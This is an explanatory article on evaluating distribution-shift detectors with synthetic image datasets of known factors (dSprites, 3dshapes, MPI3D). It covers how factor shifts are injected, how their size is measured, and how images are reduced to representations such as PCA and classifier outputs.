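# Testing shift detectors on synthetic image datasets with known factors: dSprites and 3dshapes

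## Shift detection and image datasets with known factors

Shift detection tests whether the data a machine-learning model now receives follow the same distribution as its training data. For example, a hospital may train a classifier on X-rays from one scanner and then buy another. The classifier may become less reliable on the new X-rays, and its predictions alone may not reveal this. A shift detector compares a sample of the training data with a sample of the new data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

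In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) treat shift detection as a hypothesis test. The test uses labelled images from a source distribution p and unlabelled images from a target distribution q. The null hypothesis is that p(x) = q(x), where x is an image. The target images have no labels because, in practice, their correct labels are not yet known.

Measuring how well a detector works requires cases where the truth about the shift is known. Wijaya and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on dSprites and 3dshapes, two datasets of simple computer-drawn images. A few variables, called factors, completely determine each image, such as an object's shape and size. Each dataset contains every combination of the factors' values.

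### Kinds of shift

Let x be an image and y its task label, which the deployed classifier predicts. Their joint distribution p(x, y) equals both p(x) p(y|x) and p(y) p(x|y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these four distributions changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on daytime pictures of road signs may be used at night, when the signs look different but their correct labels are the same. In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. During an epidemic, a larger share of chest X-rays show pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on them as before. In concept drift, p(y|x) changes. If an app sorts photographs of clothes into "in fashion" and "out of fashion", the same photograph of a coat may need a different label two years later. A detector that receives only unlabelled images cannot detect concept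 drift unless the images change as well.

Wijaya and colleagues use "concept shift" to mean adding or removing target images that have a particular value of a concept, for example all images with a red object. In this branch of research, a "concept" is a notion that natural language can describe, such as "striped" or "wooden" (Schwalbe, 2022, *Concept Embedding Analysis*). Removing the images with red objects changes no correct label, so this is not concept drift, and "factor shift" is a less misleading name for it.

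*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives a compact notation for factor shift. A rendering function g turns a list of factor values f into an image, x = g(f). The distribution of f differs between training and testing, while g stays fixed. In the paper's benchmark, training and test data share no combination of factor values. Tests of shift detectors usually use milder shifts that only make some values rarer or more frequent.

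How factor shift relates to the standard kinds of shift depends on the task. Suppose the classifier predicts shape. Removing half of the squares changes the share of each label but not how squares look, which is label shift. Removing half of the large objects changes the images but not the share of each shape, which is covariate shift. Strictly, removing squares is also covariate shift, because the image determines the shape, so p(y|x) stays the same when only frequencies change. A photograph does not always determine its label. A blurred picture might show either of two bird species, and if one species becomes rare, the best guess for that picture changes.

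### A shifted batch and an odd image

Shift detection is easy to confuse with anomaly detection, which tests whether a single image differs markedly from most of the source data. A batch can shift without containing any anomalous image. For example, if a batch of dSprites images contains no object of the largest size, the frequencies of the sizes have changed, but every image could also have come from the source, so an anomaly detector should not flag any of them.

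A shift detector needs a batch large enough to distinguish a shift from chance. dSprites has six sizes, all equally common. In ten random images from the source, the largest size is missing about 16 percent of the time, (5/6)^10, so its absence is weak evidence of a shift. With fifty images, this happens in about one batch in nine thousand. Conversely, a single photograph of a cat among ten thousand sprites is an obvious anomaly, but it hardly changes the distribution, and a test on the whole batch may well miss it.

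### dSprites and 3dshapes

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing a white two-dimensional shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart. It has 6 possible scales, evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1, 40 rotations between 0 and 2π, and 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The dataset also includes colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white, and most later work leaves it out. The images are stored in a fixed order, so an image's index determines its factor values.

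Each 3dshapes image shows a single object in a room, in colour and with depth. As in dSprites, the images are 64 by 64 pixels and every combination of factors occurs once, which gives 480,000 images. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) lists 10 floor hues, 10 wall hues, 10 object hues, 8 scales, 4 shapes and 15 orientations from −30 to 30 degrees. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, hosts both datasets in its public code repositories.

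dSprites and 3dshapes were made to study disentangled representations, not to test shift detectors. A representation is a short list of numbers to which a network reduces an image. Kim and Mnih (2018), who first used 3dshapes in *Disentangling by Factorising*, call a representation disentangled if each number corresponds to exactly one underlying factor. Checking this requires knowing the factors, so Matthey and colleagues present dSprites as a "unit test" for models that learn without labels. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins and colleagues (2016) had already used 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares, with neighbouring factor values so close together that an object appears to move, grow and turn smoothly. Both datasets are still used for this purpose, for example by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who tested a new method on them in *Disentanglement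 in Difference*.

A network trained on dSprites does not necessarily learn one number per factor. The factors are independent because of how the makers built the grid, so in images drawn at random from the full set, shape gives no information about scale. The numbers a network learns may not be independent, and Zhang and colleagues point out that even when they are statistically independent, they need not match factors that mean anything to a person. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then tries to redraw the image from them. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, found that shape and scale tended to merge into a single number, while one position could be spread over several.

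Michlo, Klein and James (2022) go further in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* and argue that such networks disentangle these datasets largely by accident. The networks place images close together if their pixels are similar, and in the usual benchmarks a small change in a factor also changes the pixels only slightly. To test this explanation, they built a dataset of squares in which any two values of a factor were equally far apart in pixels. The factors were as simple as before, but the networks no longer separated them. Independent factors in a dataset therefore do not guarantee independent factors in the learned representation that a shift detector uses.

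### What known factors offer a tester

The main attraction of dSprites and 3dshapes is that the tester knows the true change. If a detector reports a shift in scale, the tester can check whether the scales really shifted.

The complete grid also lets a tester change one factor alone. Removing every dSprites image with the largest scale leaves 614,400 images, with 204,800 each of squares, ellipses and hearts, and the rotations and positions stay balanced. An alarm after this change can only be due to scale. The tester can also set the strength of the shift by choosing what share of the images it affects, and can repeat the experiment as often as needed. Wijaya and colleagues used only 100,000 of the dSprites images and 50,000 of the 3dshapes images, which was enough for target batches of up to 10,000 images and 100 runs of each configuration.

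A control without any shift is just as useful. Two random samples from the same grid have the same distribution by construction, so any alarm is a false alarm. Wijaya and colleagues included this case for that reason. Collected data doesn't offer the same certainty. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the standard split into training and test images set off a detector.

Natural photographs offer little of this. Most come without factor labels, and the factors that people perceive are often not independent, as Schwalbe remarks. Caltech-UCSD Birds, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, is among the better-documented examples, with 312 yes-or-no labels per image for features such as wing colour and beak shape. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) worked with both this set and dSprites in *Now You See Me (CME)*. For the birds, they had to use a cleaning step that reduced noise in the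 labels and kept 112 of the 312. Even then, they could not say which features a good classifier must have learned, because the dataset does not define how the features determine the species. When the task was to classify shape in dSprites, they knew that a good classifier must have learned shape and needed no other factor.

It would also be hard to shift a single factor in the bird photographs. Removing all birds with a red head would remove most or all of some species, along with their characteristic wings, beaks and habitats. A detector's alarm could then have several causes, and about 59 photographs per species would leave little room to balance the other factors by selecting images.

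### Rotation labels that the image does not settle

The grid's most troublesome irregularity concerns rotation in dSprites. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, an ellipse after a half turn, and a heart only after a full turn. Schott and colleagues conclude that different rotations can give the same image, whereas Matthey and colleagues state that they chose the factor values so that all pixel outputs were different.

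The spacing of the angles may explain much of this disagreement. If the 40 values run evenly from 0 to 2π with both ends included, each step is 360/39 degrees, or about 9.2, so a quarter turn is not a whole number of steps. Most squares then have no exact duplicate at another angle, but each has near-duplicates whose outlines differ by only 2.3 degrees, a very small difference at 64 by 64 pixels. The first and last angles would be equivalent for every shape, even hearts. If the steps are exactly 9 degrees, squares repeat every ten steps. In either case, the image of a square contains almost no information for distinguishing between about four rotation labels.

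Wijaya and colleagues trained a network to predict every factor of dSprites. It reached 100 percent accuracy on shape and scale, 87 and 88 percent on the two positions, and only 52 percent on rotation. A network limited only by symmetry would predict rotation correctly for all the hearts, half of the ellipses and a quarter of the squares, or about 58 percent overall, so symmetry could account for most of the shortfall. Schott and colleagues tested this directly by keeping only rotations below 90 degrees. They scored their models with R², which is 100 percent for perfect prediction and zero for always guessing the average. Most models had scored between 70 and 95 percent on a random split of the data, and they came close to 100 percent without the ambiguous rotations.

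A factor can therefore shift while the images do not. If a tester replaces squares rotated by around 0 degrees with squares rotated by around 90, the labels change a lot but the pictures hardly differ. A detector that reports no shift is then correct about the images, although the scoring would count a miss. Rotation is also an exception to the rule that factor shift leaves the correct labels unchanged. If rotation were the task label, a change in how often each rotation occurs would change the most likely label for the same picture of a square.

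There are two common fixes. One is to restrict the angles, as Schott and colleagues did. *DSReg* (2026) likewise keeps only a quarter turn, because the image does not uniquely determine orientation over a full turn. This discards three quarters of the rotations, even for the heart, whose orientation was never ambiguous. The other fix, used in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), is to merge the labels, so that squares at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees all count as having the same orientation. This keeps every image but makes the factors less independent, since a heart can then have a merged label of, say, 200 degrees, but a square cannot.

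3dshapes does not have this problem. Schott and colleagues list its orientation factor as the azimuth of the camera, so the view of the whole room turns and the angle remains visible even when the object is round. Wijaya and colleagues' network predicted the orientation with 100 percent accuracy.

### Unequal factors and noiseless pictures

Changing one factor by one step can alter an image's pixels far more than changing another factor by one step. Michlo and colleagues measured this by sampling pairs of images that differ in a single factor and computing the mean squared difference between their pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

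| dSprites factor | Mean squared difference | 3dshapes factor | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | 0.0584 | Wall hue | 0.1122 |
| Horizontal position | 0.0559 | Floor hue | 0.1086 |
| Scale | 0.0250 | Object hue | 0.0416 |
| Shape | 0.0214 | Shape | 0.0207 |
| Rotation | 0.0172 | Scale | 0.0182 |
| | | Orientation | 0.0116 |
| Any two images | 0.0754 | Any two images | 0.2432 |

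Since dSprites pixels are either black or white, the dSprites figures are the share of pixels that differ. Changing the vertical position alters about 240 of the 4,096 pixels on average, and changing the rotation alters about 70. The gap is wider in 3dshapes, where the walls and the floor fill much of the frame. Changing the wall hue there has almost ten times the effect of changing the orientation. A detector that works from overall pixel variation will probably detect new wall colours much sooner than new viewing angles, even if the tester alters the same share of images. A high detection rate for one of these shifts is weak evidence about the detection rate for the other.

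Matthey and colleagues also state that they added no noise to the dSprites images, so the same factor values always produce the same pixels. This makes the task easier than it would be with photographs, where a detector must ignore small differences caused by the sensor and the light, even between two pictures of the same object. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) describes visible aliasing in the dSprites images, the staircase edges that appear when software rotates or rescales a shape on a coarse grid. It avoids the problem by drawing the shapes at 256 by 256 pixels before reducing them. In the original images, the pattern of these edges varies with angle and size, and a network might infer a factor partly from that pattern.

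Researchers have produced more complicated versions of dSprites, though the images are still drawings. Noisy-dSprites puts the white shapes on a noisy background, and Scream-dSprites uses patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* as the background.

### MPI3D

Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, photographed real objects in every combination of factor values. They mounted 3D-printed objects on a robotic arm inside a closed cage, with black sheets to keep out stray light, three lamps, and three cameras at different heights. Their dataset, MPI3D, has 1,036,800 photographs covering seven factors: 6 object colours, 6 shapes, 2 sizes, 3 camera heights, 3 background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. (The paper mentions four shapes at one point but lists six, and only six gives the right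 total.) The same scenes also exist as realistic computer renderings and as simple "toy" renderings, with the same number of images in each version, so one can compare a method's performance on a photograph and on a rendering of the same scene.

The design avoids the rotation problem in dSprites. All six shapes have an axis of symmetry, but the arm never turns an object about such an axis, so every joint movement is visible. The photographs also include effects that renderings tend to lack, such as colour fringes from the lens and the way light reflects off real surfaces.

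It is less clear how much of the added difficulty comes from the camera. Schott and colleagues tested how well networks predict factor values outside the range of their training data, and saw larger drops on MPI3D than on dSprites or 3dshapes. When they replaced the photographs with renderings of the same scenes, the results barely changed. They suspect that the geometry is the harder part, because the arm turns objects in three dimensions and a network has to guess at the parts hidden in a two-dimensional image. MPI3D also keeps the artificial balance of the older datasets. Every colour occurs equally often with every shape, in the same even light, unlike in ordinary photographs.

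## How a shift is injected into one factor

Let w_v be the share of source images in which a factor, such as scale, has the value v. The source distribution is then a mixture:

p(x) = Σ_v w_v p(x|v)

Here p(x|v) is the distribution of images with the value v. In dSprites, scale has six values, so p(x) mixes six groups of images, each with a weight of 1/6. After a shift in scale, the target distribution is

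q(x) = Σ_v w′_v p(x|v)

Only the weights differ. Large hearts look the same as before, but they are rarer or more common.

This holds only if the tester picks images at random among those with the chosen value. If the tester removes large squares but no large hearts, the remaining large objects include fewer squares, so p(x|v) changes too. Such cases need a mixture over complete combinations of factor values. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, write this mixture as p(factors) × p(image|factors), where only the first term changes. In dSprites, every factor shift is then a new set of weights on the same images.

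### Removing half of the largest objects

A knockout removes a share δ of the images that have a chosen factor value. For example, the full dSprites set has 122,880 images at each of six scales. Removing half of the images at the largest scale (δ = 0.5) deletes 61,440 images and leaves 675,840. The largest scale then makes up 61,440/675,840 = 1/11 of the data instead of 1/6, and each of the other five scales makes up 2/11.

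The size of this change can be measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. The largest scale loses 1/6 − 1/11 = 5/66 and the other five gain 1/66 each, so the distance is 5/66, or about 7.6 percent. This is a small shift. If a single image is equally likely to come from the source or the target, even the best possible classifier would identify its origin correctly only 53.8 percent of the time. In a batch of 20 images, the expected number of objects at the largest scale falls from 3.3 to 1.8, and random variation between batches can easily hide this drop.

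If a factor has K equally common values and the tester removes a share δ of one of them, the distance is δ(K − 1) / (K(K − δ)). The same δ therefore produces very different shifts in different factors:

| Factor | Values | δ = 10% | δ = 50% | δ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites shape | 3 | 2.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| 3dshapes shape | 4 | 1.9% | 10.7% | 25.0% |
| dSprites scale | 6 | 1.4% | 7.6% | 16.7% |
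| 3dshapes wall, floor or object hue | 10 | 0.9% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| dSprites horizontal or vertical position | 32 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.1% |

Removing every object at one horizontal position changes the distribution less than removing half of the largest objects. The formula assumes that each image matches only one value of the factor, so it does not apply to rotation in dSprites.

### From the dataset to a batch

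*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared shift detectors on handwritten digits and small photographs. Wijaya and colleagues followed its procedure closely, which begins by splitting the data at random. They used 70,000 dSprites images for training, 15,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. For 3dshapes, they used 30,000, 10,000 and 10,000.

The tester uses the training images to fit the method that reduces each image to a few numbers. The validation images represent the source. The tester injects the shift into the test images only, then draws a batch from the altered test set, and the detector compares this batch with the validation images. Comparing it with the training images instead could cause a false alarm, because a network often gives more confident outputs on images it was trained on than on new ones.

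The test set limits batch size. The largest batches contain 10,000 images, which is the whole 3dshapes test set. If the tester removes half of the images with one of the eight scales, only about 9,375 are left. Wijaya and colleagues do not state whether their largest batches were then smaller or contained repeated images. Even without a shift, all 3dshapes batches of 10,000 drawn without repeats contain the same images, unless the tester splits the data again. Rabanser and colleagues averaged their results over five random splits between validation and test images.

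### Removing, adding and withholding values

Wijaya and colleagues distinguish a class knockout from a shift in a concept, although both change mixture weights. In a class knockout, they remove images with one task label, by default the most common one, whereas Rabanser and colleagues always removed images from class 0. The shapes in dSprites are equally common except by chance, so removing the most common one means picking a shape more or less at random.

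A class knockout is also much weaker in 3dshapes than in dSprites. The dSprites task has three classes, one per shape, while the 3dshapes task has 32, one for each combination of shape and scale. Removing half of one class gives a distance of 13.3 percent in dSprites but only 1.5 percent in 3dshapes, so the knockout detection rates on the two datasets are for shifts of different sizes.

A tester can also make a value more common. Doubling the number of largest objects in dSprites raises their share from 1/6 to 2/7, a distance of 11.9 percent. The extra images can be copies, but taking unused images with the same scale from the full grid avoids repeats. For the extreme case, the notebook that Burgess and Kim published with 3dshapes has a function that draws a batch in which one factor has a fixed value, for example only red floors, while the other factors vary at random. Mixing such a batch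 with an ordinary one gives a shift of any intermediate strength. If 20 percent of the images come from the red-floor batch, red floors rise from 10 to 28 percent of the total.

To test a value that never occurred in training, the tester has to remove it, say the largest scale, from the source data before training the networks, and then include it in the target data. Wiles and colleagues call this unseen data shift. They require at least two values of the factor to remain in the training data, so that a model has a chance to learn to ignore the factor. In a milder version, which they call "low-data drift", some values are rare in training but not absent. In both cases the training data are uneven and the test data uniform, which is the reverse of Wijaya and colleagues' shifts.

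Removing a value from the source gives the same total variation distance as removing it from the target, which is 16.7 percent for the largest scale. A detector may still perform differently in the two cases, because a network that has never been trained on the largest objects can give almost any output for them. Removing values from the source also takes more compute, since each choice of withheld value requires newly trained networks.

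A combination of factor values can be new even if each value appears in the training data. For example, the training data may contain small objects, cubes and blue objects, but no small blue cubes. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) built splits of dSprites and 3dshapes that separate new combinations from new values. They classify each split by the minimum number of factor values that a test image shares with its closest training image.

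### Changing how two factors occur together

A tester can make two factors correlated in the source and remove or reverse the correlation in the target. dSprites objects are all white, so a tester has to colour them before using colour as a factor. In one example from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), all squares in the training data are red, all ellipses yellow and all hearts blue, while every shape occurs in every colour in the test data. The correlation can also be partial. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022), a coefficient sets how strongly a sprite's colour depends on its shape, and at a value of 1, shape determines colour entirely.

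Wiles and colleagues regard correlations and uneven frequencies as the building blocks of shifts. Any shift in two factors changes how often the values of one occur, how the other depends on it, or both.

A changed correlation can be a large shift that leaves each factor's own frequencies untouched. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, constructed such a case from 3dshapes, using only two shapes and two object hues. The table gives the share of images in the source and then in the target:

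| | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 10% → 40% | 40% → 10% |
| Cylinder | 40% → 10% | 10% → 40% |

Half of the objects are cubes and half are red, both before and after the shift, but the total variation distance is 60 percent, about eight times that of the scale example. A detector that checks the frequencies of shape and hue separately would miss this shift at any batch size.

### Shifts in 3dshapes with published proportions

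An and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier that is equally accurate for different groups remains so after a shift. They did not test detectors, but they published the exact proportions behind their shifts, so a tester can rebuild them. The classifier predicts shape, object hue stands in for a sensitive attribute such as race, and scale is a factor that should not matter. Their four shifts are:

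| Shift | Source | Target | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More large objects | The eight scales, from small to large, have shares of 4, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 sixteenths | The same shares in reverse order | 50% |
| Reversed correlation | 20% of cubes and 80% of cylinders are red | 80% of cubes and 20% of cylinders are red | 60% |
| New scales | Only the two smallest scales, half each | All eight scales, equally often | 75% |
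| New scales and reversed correlation | As in the two rows above | As in the two rows above | 75% |

An and colleagues describe the target in the third shift as containing only large objects, but the proportions they list make all eight scales equally common. With only large objects, the source and target would have no images in common, and the distance would be 100 percent. The last two rows also show that the distance doesn't always increase when more has changed. With these proportions, it is 75 percent whether new scales are introduced alone or together with a reversed correlation.

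All four shifts are far stronger than the scale example, and strong shifts limit how many distinct images a tester can draw. Two shapes, two object hues and all values of the other factors give 48,000 images. The source of the third shift allows only two scales, which leaves 12,000 images, or 3,000 for each combination of shape and object hue. One of these combinations must make up 40 percent of the sample, so a tester can draw at most 7,500 images without repeats.

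### Editing finished images

Testers also shift, turn, enlarge or blur the finished pictures. In the terms of the mixture formula, this leaves the weights alone and changes p(x|v), so it is not a factor shift, even when the edit resembles one. Rabanser and colleagues used three intensities:

| Edit | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Random rotation, degrees | 10 | 40 | 90 |
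| Horizontal and vertical translation | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Zoom in | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Wijaya and colleagues reused the noise levels and added shearing, which slants the picture, and flipping. The effect of the noise depends on the scale of the pixel values, which they do not state. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is practically invisible if brightness runs from 0 to 255, but it is as large as the difference between black and white if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

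Translation is the clearest example of how editing an image differs from shifting a factor. To shift the position factor in dSprites, a tester selects different images from the grid, such as more with the object on the right, so every target image could also have come from the source. According to Google's *dsprites reloading example* (2017), a notebook for the dataset, no object crosses the image border, and the white pixels lie mainly in the centre half of the frame.

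Translating a finished image can push the object partly or wholly out of the frame. A 40 percent translation to the right moves the contents of a 64-pixel image by about 26 pixels, so an object at the right edge of the centre half, around pixel 48, would move to about pixel 74, outside the frame. Other objects would be cut off at the edge. The target then contains partial shapes and empty images that never occur in the source, and a detector may respond to these rather than to the change in position. Translating by a fraction of a pixel can also create grey edges in a dataset that is purely black and white.

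Conversely, a small translation can change every image but barely change the distribution, so the share of images edited is a poor guide to the size of the shift. The 32 horizontal positions span roughly half of the 64-pixel width, so one grid step is about one pixel. If a tester moves every object one step to the right, 31 of the 32 new positions were already in the source. The distribution changes by only 1/32, or 3.1 percent, the same as if the tester had removed all objects at the leftmost position.

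Zooming into a dSprites picture enlarges the object, as the scale factor does, but it also moves the object away from the centre. An object that already has the largest scale becomes larger than any in the grid. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) still uses translation and zoom to target position and scale in dSprites, which is reasonable for separating factors in a learned representation. For 3dshapes, it changes the hue of the object, floor and wall regions separately. This is closer to a real factor shift, though the new hues can fall between the ten in the grid.

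The scale factor in 3dshapes changes the object's size inside a fixed room. Cropping and padding a picture resize the room as well, although An and colleagues state that these operations change the object's scale perfectly.

Position is not a factor in 3dshapes, so a translation moves the whole scene and doesn't correspond to any listed factor. It also uncovers a strip at the border that the software has to fill. Rabanser and colleagues wrote their sample code with Keras, a neural network library. The image tool described in Keras' *Image Preprocessing* fills uncovered pixels with the nearest value by default. This usually extends the black background on dSprites, but on 3dshapes it smears the edges of the wall and floor across the strip, which gives a detector another clue unrelated to the factors.

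### Intensity and affected fraction

Wijaya and colleagues varied three settings: the intensity of the shift (small, medium or large), the affected fraction δ (10, 50 or 100 percent) and the batch size (10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 images). They also combined different kinds of shift.

For noise and other edits, the affected fraction δ is the share of all test images that the tester alters. For a knockout, it can only sensibly be the share of images with the chosen value that the tester removes. The largest objects, for example, appear in only a sixth of dSprites images, so removing them could not remove half of the set. At δ = 50 percent, noise therefore affects half of all test images, while a knockout of the largest scale removes one in twelve.

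The intensity of a factor shift is harder to interpret. For noise, intensity is the standard deviation, and for translation, it is how far the image moves. But Wijaya and colleagues also report results for "small", "medium" and "large" shifts in scale and position without defining these levels. Intensity might be another name for δ, although they list the two as separate settings. They also don't specify which value they changed or whether each result came from adding or removing images. If a "medium" shift in scale meant removing images of one scale, the distance between the original and shifted distributions could be from 1.4 to 16.7 percent, depending on δ. It could be larger if they added images or changed several scales at once. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by treating knockout as a single kind of shift, which they grouped with the small ones, and varying only δ.

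Their detection rates can still be used to rank detectors tested on the same shifted batches, but not to determine how small a change in scale a detector can find, because the size of the change is unknown.

### Separating the property from the splitting rule

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) makes such choices explicit by describing each shift with two functions. A characterization function c measures a property of each example, and a splitting function f uses the result to assign the example to the "seen" part, for training and validation, or the "unseen" part, for testing. Either function can change while the other stays the same.

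Their data are about 45,000 recorded traffic scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset rather than images. The task is to predict how road users will move. In one benchmark, c is a score for how relevant a scenario is to the car's safety, and f reserves the top 15 percent for testing. In another, c describes the layout of the roads, and f reserves clusters of unusual layouts. The control is a random split. There, the error in the predicted end point, averaged over five predictors, was only 0.6 percent higher on the test scenarios than on the validation scenarios.

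For dSprites, c could return the scale and f could remove half of the images with the largest scale. This describes the shift completely, so another tester can repeat it. Changing f to remove a tenth of those images instead of half changes only the strength of the shift.

The separation alone does not guarantee that only one thing changes. In a third benchmark, c counts the road users that have no influence on the car's behaviour, and f reserves the 15 percent of scenarios with the most of them for testing. Navarro and colleagues then delete these road users from the test scenarios, so the benchmark both selects scenarios and edits them. The end-point error was 21 percent higher on the test scenarios, but it is impossible to tell from this figure alone how much of the increase came from the deletion and how much from choosing crowded scenes.

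The choice of c matters even without any editing. If c counted the white pixels in a dSprites image instead of reading its scale label, the top 15 percent would consist mostly of large objects. Unless the three shapes cover equal areas at the same scale, it would also contain too many of one shape, and the tester would have shifted shape as well as scale.

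## What the detector sees: reducing images to a few numbers

Once a tester has drawn a shifted batch, the detector has to compare it with the source images. Comparing the images directly is difficult because a dSprites image has 4,096 pixel values and a 3dshapes image has 12,288 (three per pixel), while a batch may contain only a hundred images. Testing every pixel separately requires thousands of tests, each with a very strict threshold to keep false alarms rare overall. A single test on whole images avoids this, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that such tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Most detectors therefore reduce each image to a shorter representation first.

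The table shows how many numbers per image the main representations contain. Apart from raw pixels, Wijaya and colleagues compared all of them.

| Representation | dSprites | 3dshapes | Labels needed to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 4,096 | 12,288 | None |
| Principal components | 42 | 8 | None |
| Sparse random projection | 42 | 8 | None |
| Task classifier's class probabilities (BBSDs) | 3 | 32 | Task label |
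| Task classifier's predicted class (BBSDh) | 1 | 1 | Task label |
| Probabilities for the values of every factor (CBSDs) | 113 | 57 | Every factor |
| Predicted value of every factor (CBSDh) | 5 | 6 | Every factor |

Any reduction can hide a shift, because different images may have the same representation. If the source and target images have the same distribution, so do their representations, but the reverse does not hold. The total variation distance between the representations cannot exceed the distance between the images. For example, removing half of the largest dSprites objects creates a distance of 7.6 percent between the source and target images. A good representation keeps most of that distance in a few numbers that a test can handle.

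### Pixels, principal components and random projections

Using raw pixels discards no information if one test considers them all jointly, but testing them one at a time ignores how they vary together. Suppose two pixels, each black or white, always match in the source images and always differ in the target images. If each pixel is white half of the time in both sets, separate tests will miss the shift.

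Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the source images vary most. Each component is a weighted sum of the pixels. The first accounts for as much of the variance as possible, and each later one for as much of the rest as possible while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. Wijaya and colleagues kept 42 components for dSprites and 8 for 3dshapes, which explained roughly 80 percent of the variance in each dataset.

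The 3dshapes images need fewer components, despite being colourful, because most of their variance comes from the wall and floor hues, as Michlo and colleagues' measurements indicate. PCA captures these hues easily because a new wall colour alters many pixels in the same way. The eight components may therefore contain little besides background colours, and most of the information about orientation, which changes the pixels least, may be in the discarded 20 percent.

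Position causes most of the variance in dSprites. A moving object turns different pixels on and off, and a few weighted sums cannot describe this well, which probably explains the 42 components. The reduction should keep some information about scale, because the total white area is a weighted sum of the pixels.

Sparse random projection also computes weighted sums, but with random weights. For D pixel values and K output numbers, each weight is +√(v/K) or −√(v/K), each with probability 1/(2v), and otherwise zero. The usual choice is v = √D. (Rabanser and colleagues print v = 1/√D, which would give probabilities above 1.) For dSprites, v is 64, so each output number adds or subtracts about 64 of the 4,096 pixels. If an object covers 200 pixels, only about three of those 64 fall on it. The method is fast and its weights are chosen without regard to the factors, but each output number is a very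 noisy measure of a factor such as scale.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder has an encoder φ that compresses the image and a decoder ψ that reconstructs it. Training minimises the squared difference between the original x and the copy ψ(φ(x)). The detector then uses only the encoder's output. Unlike PCA, an encoder can combine pixels in non-linear ways, so it could in principle represent an object's position with two numbers.

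Rabanser and colleagues used trained and untrained encoders with 32 outputs. An untrained encoder, which has random weights, acts as a non-linear random projection. Surprisingly, it gave the best results of all their representations with a single test on all 32 outputs. Wijaya and colleagues did not test autoencoders, so the results here are Rabanser and colleagues' results on handwritten digits and small photographs.

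A trained autoencoder tends to neglect factors that affect few pixels, since errors in them add little to the squared difference. In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) call factors with a large effect on the pixels "loud". They trained a type of variational autoencoder on two versions of dSprites, each with four horizontal and four vertical positions. The positions were ten grid steps apart in one version and adjacent in the other. With the widely spaced positions, the other factors were much harder to read from the learned representation, although those factors had not changed. A detector based on such an autoencoder could therefore become worse at finding a shift in scale just because the objects' positions vary more.

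### The task classifier as a detector

The deployed classifier already reduces each image to a prediction, so a detector can compare the classifier's predictions on source and target images. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) called this black box shift detection (BBSD) in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Their motivating example is a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. For months it predicts pneumonia in 0.1 percent of patients, then one week in January it predicts it in 5 percent. Since the model is the same, the X-rays must have changed.

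They justified the method for label shift, where the share of each label changes but p(x|y) does not. Let ŷ be the predicted class. It depends on the true label only through the image, so p(ŷ|y) also stays the same. The distribution of predictions on the target is then

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The numbers p(ŷ|y) form a confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier assigns each class to images with each true label. If this matrix is invertible, different label frequencies always produce different prediction frequencies. So as long as every label in the target also occurs in the source, q(ŷ) = p(ŷ) if and only if q(y) = p(y). A detector can therefore test for label shift without any target labels.

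The classifier does not need to be very accurate. Suppose it recognises 80 percent each of squares, ellipses and hearts, and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong classes. Removing half of the squares lowers their true share from 33.3 to 20 percent, and their predicted share from 33.3 to 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 24 percent. The errors reduce the drop from 13.3 to 9.3 points, but the shift is still visible.

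An invertible confusion matrix does rule out a classifier that cannot distinguish two of the classes. If a classifier labels both squares and ellipses "square" half the time and "ellipse" half the time, replacing all squares with ellipses would not change the frequencies of its predictions. In practice, classifiers often fail by never predicting a rare class. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities in this case. The classifier may give "heart" a probability of 0.3 for real hearts and 0.05 for other shapes, which is informative even if "heart" is never the most probable class. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) distinguishes a hard confusion matrix, which counts predicted classes, from a soft one, which averages probabilities.

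Lipton and colleagues tried their method on MNIST by removing images of the digit 5. With half of the fives missing, a test on the classifier's outputs was more powerful than a kernel test on the images, and it improved further when the classifier was trained for longer.
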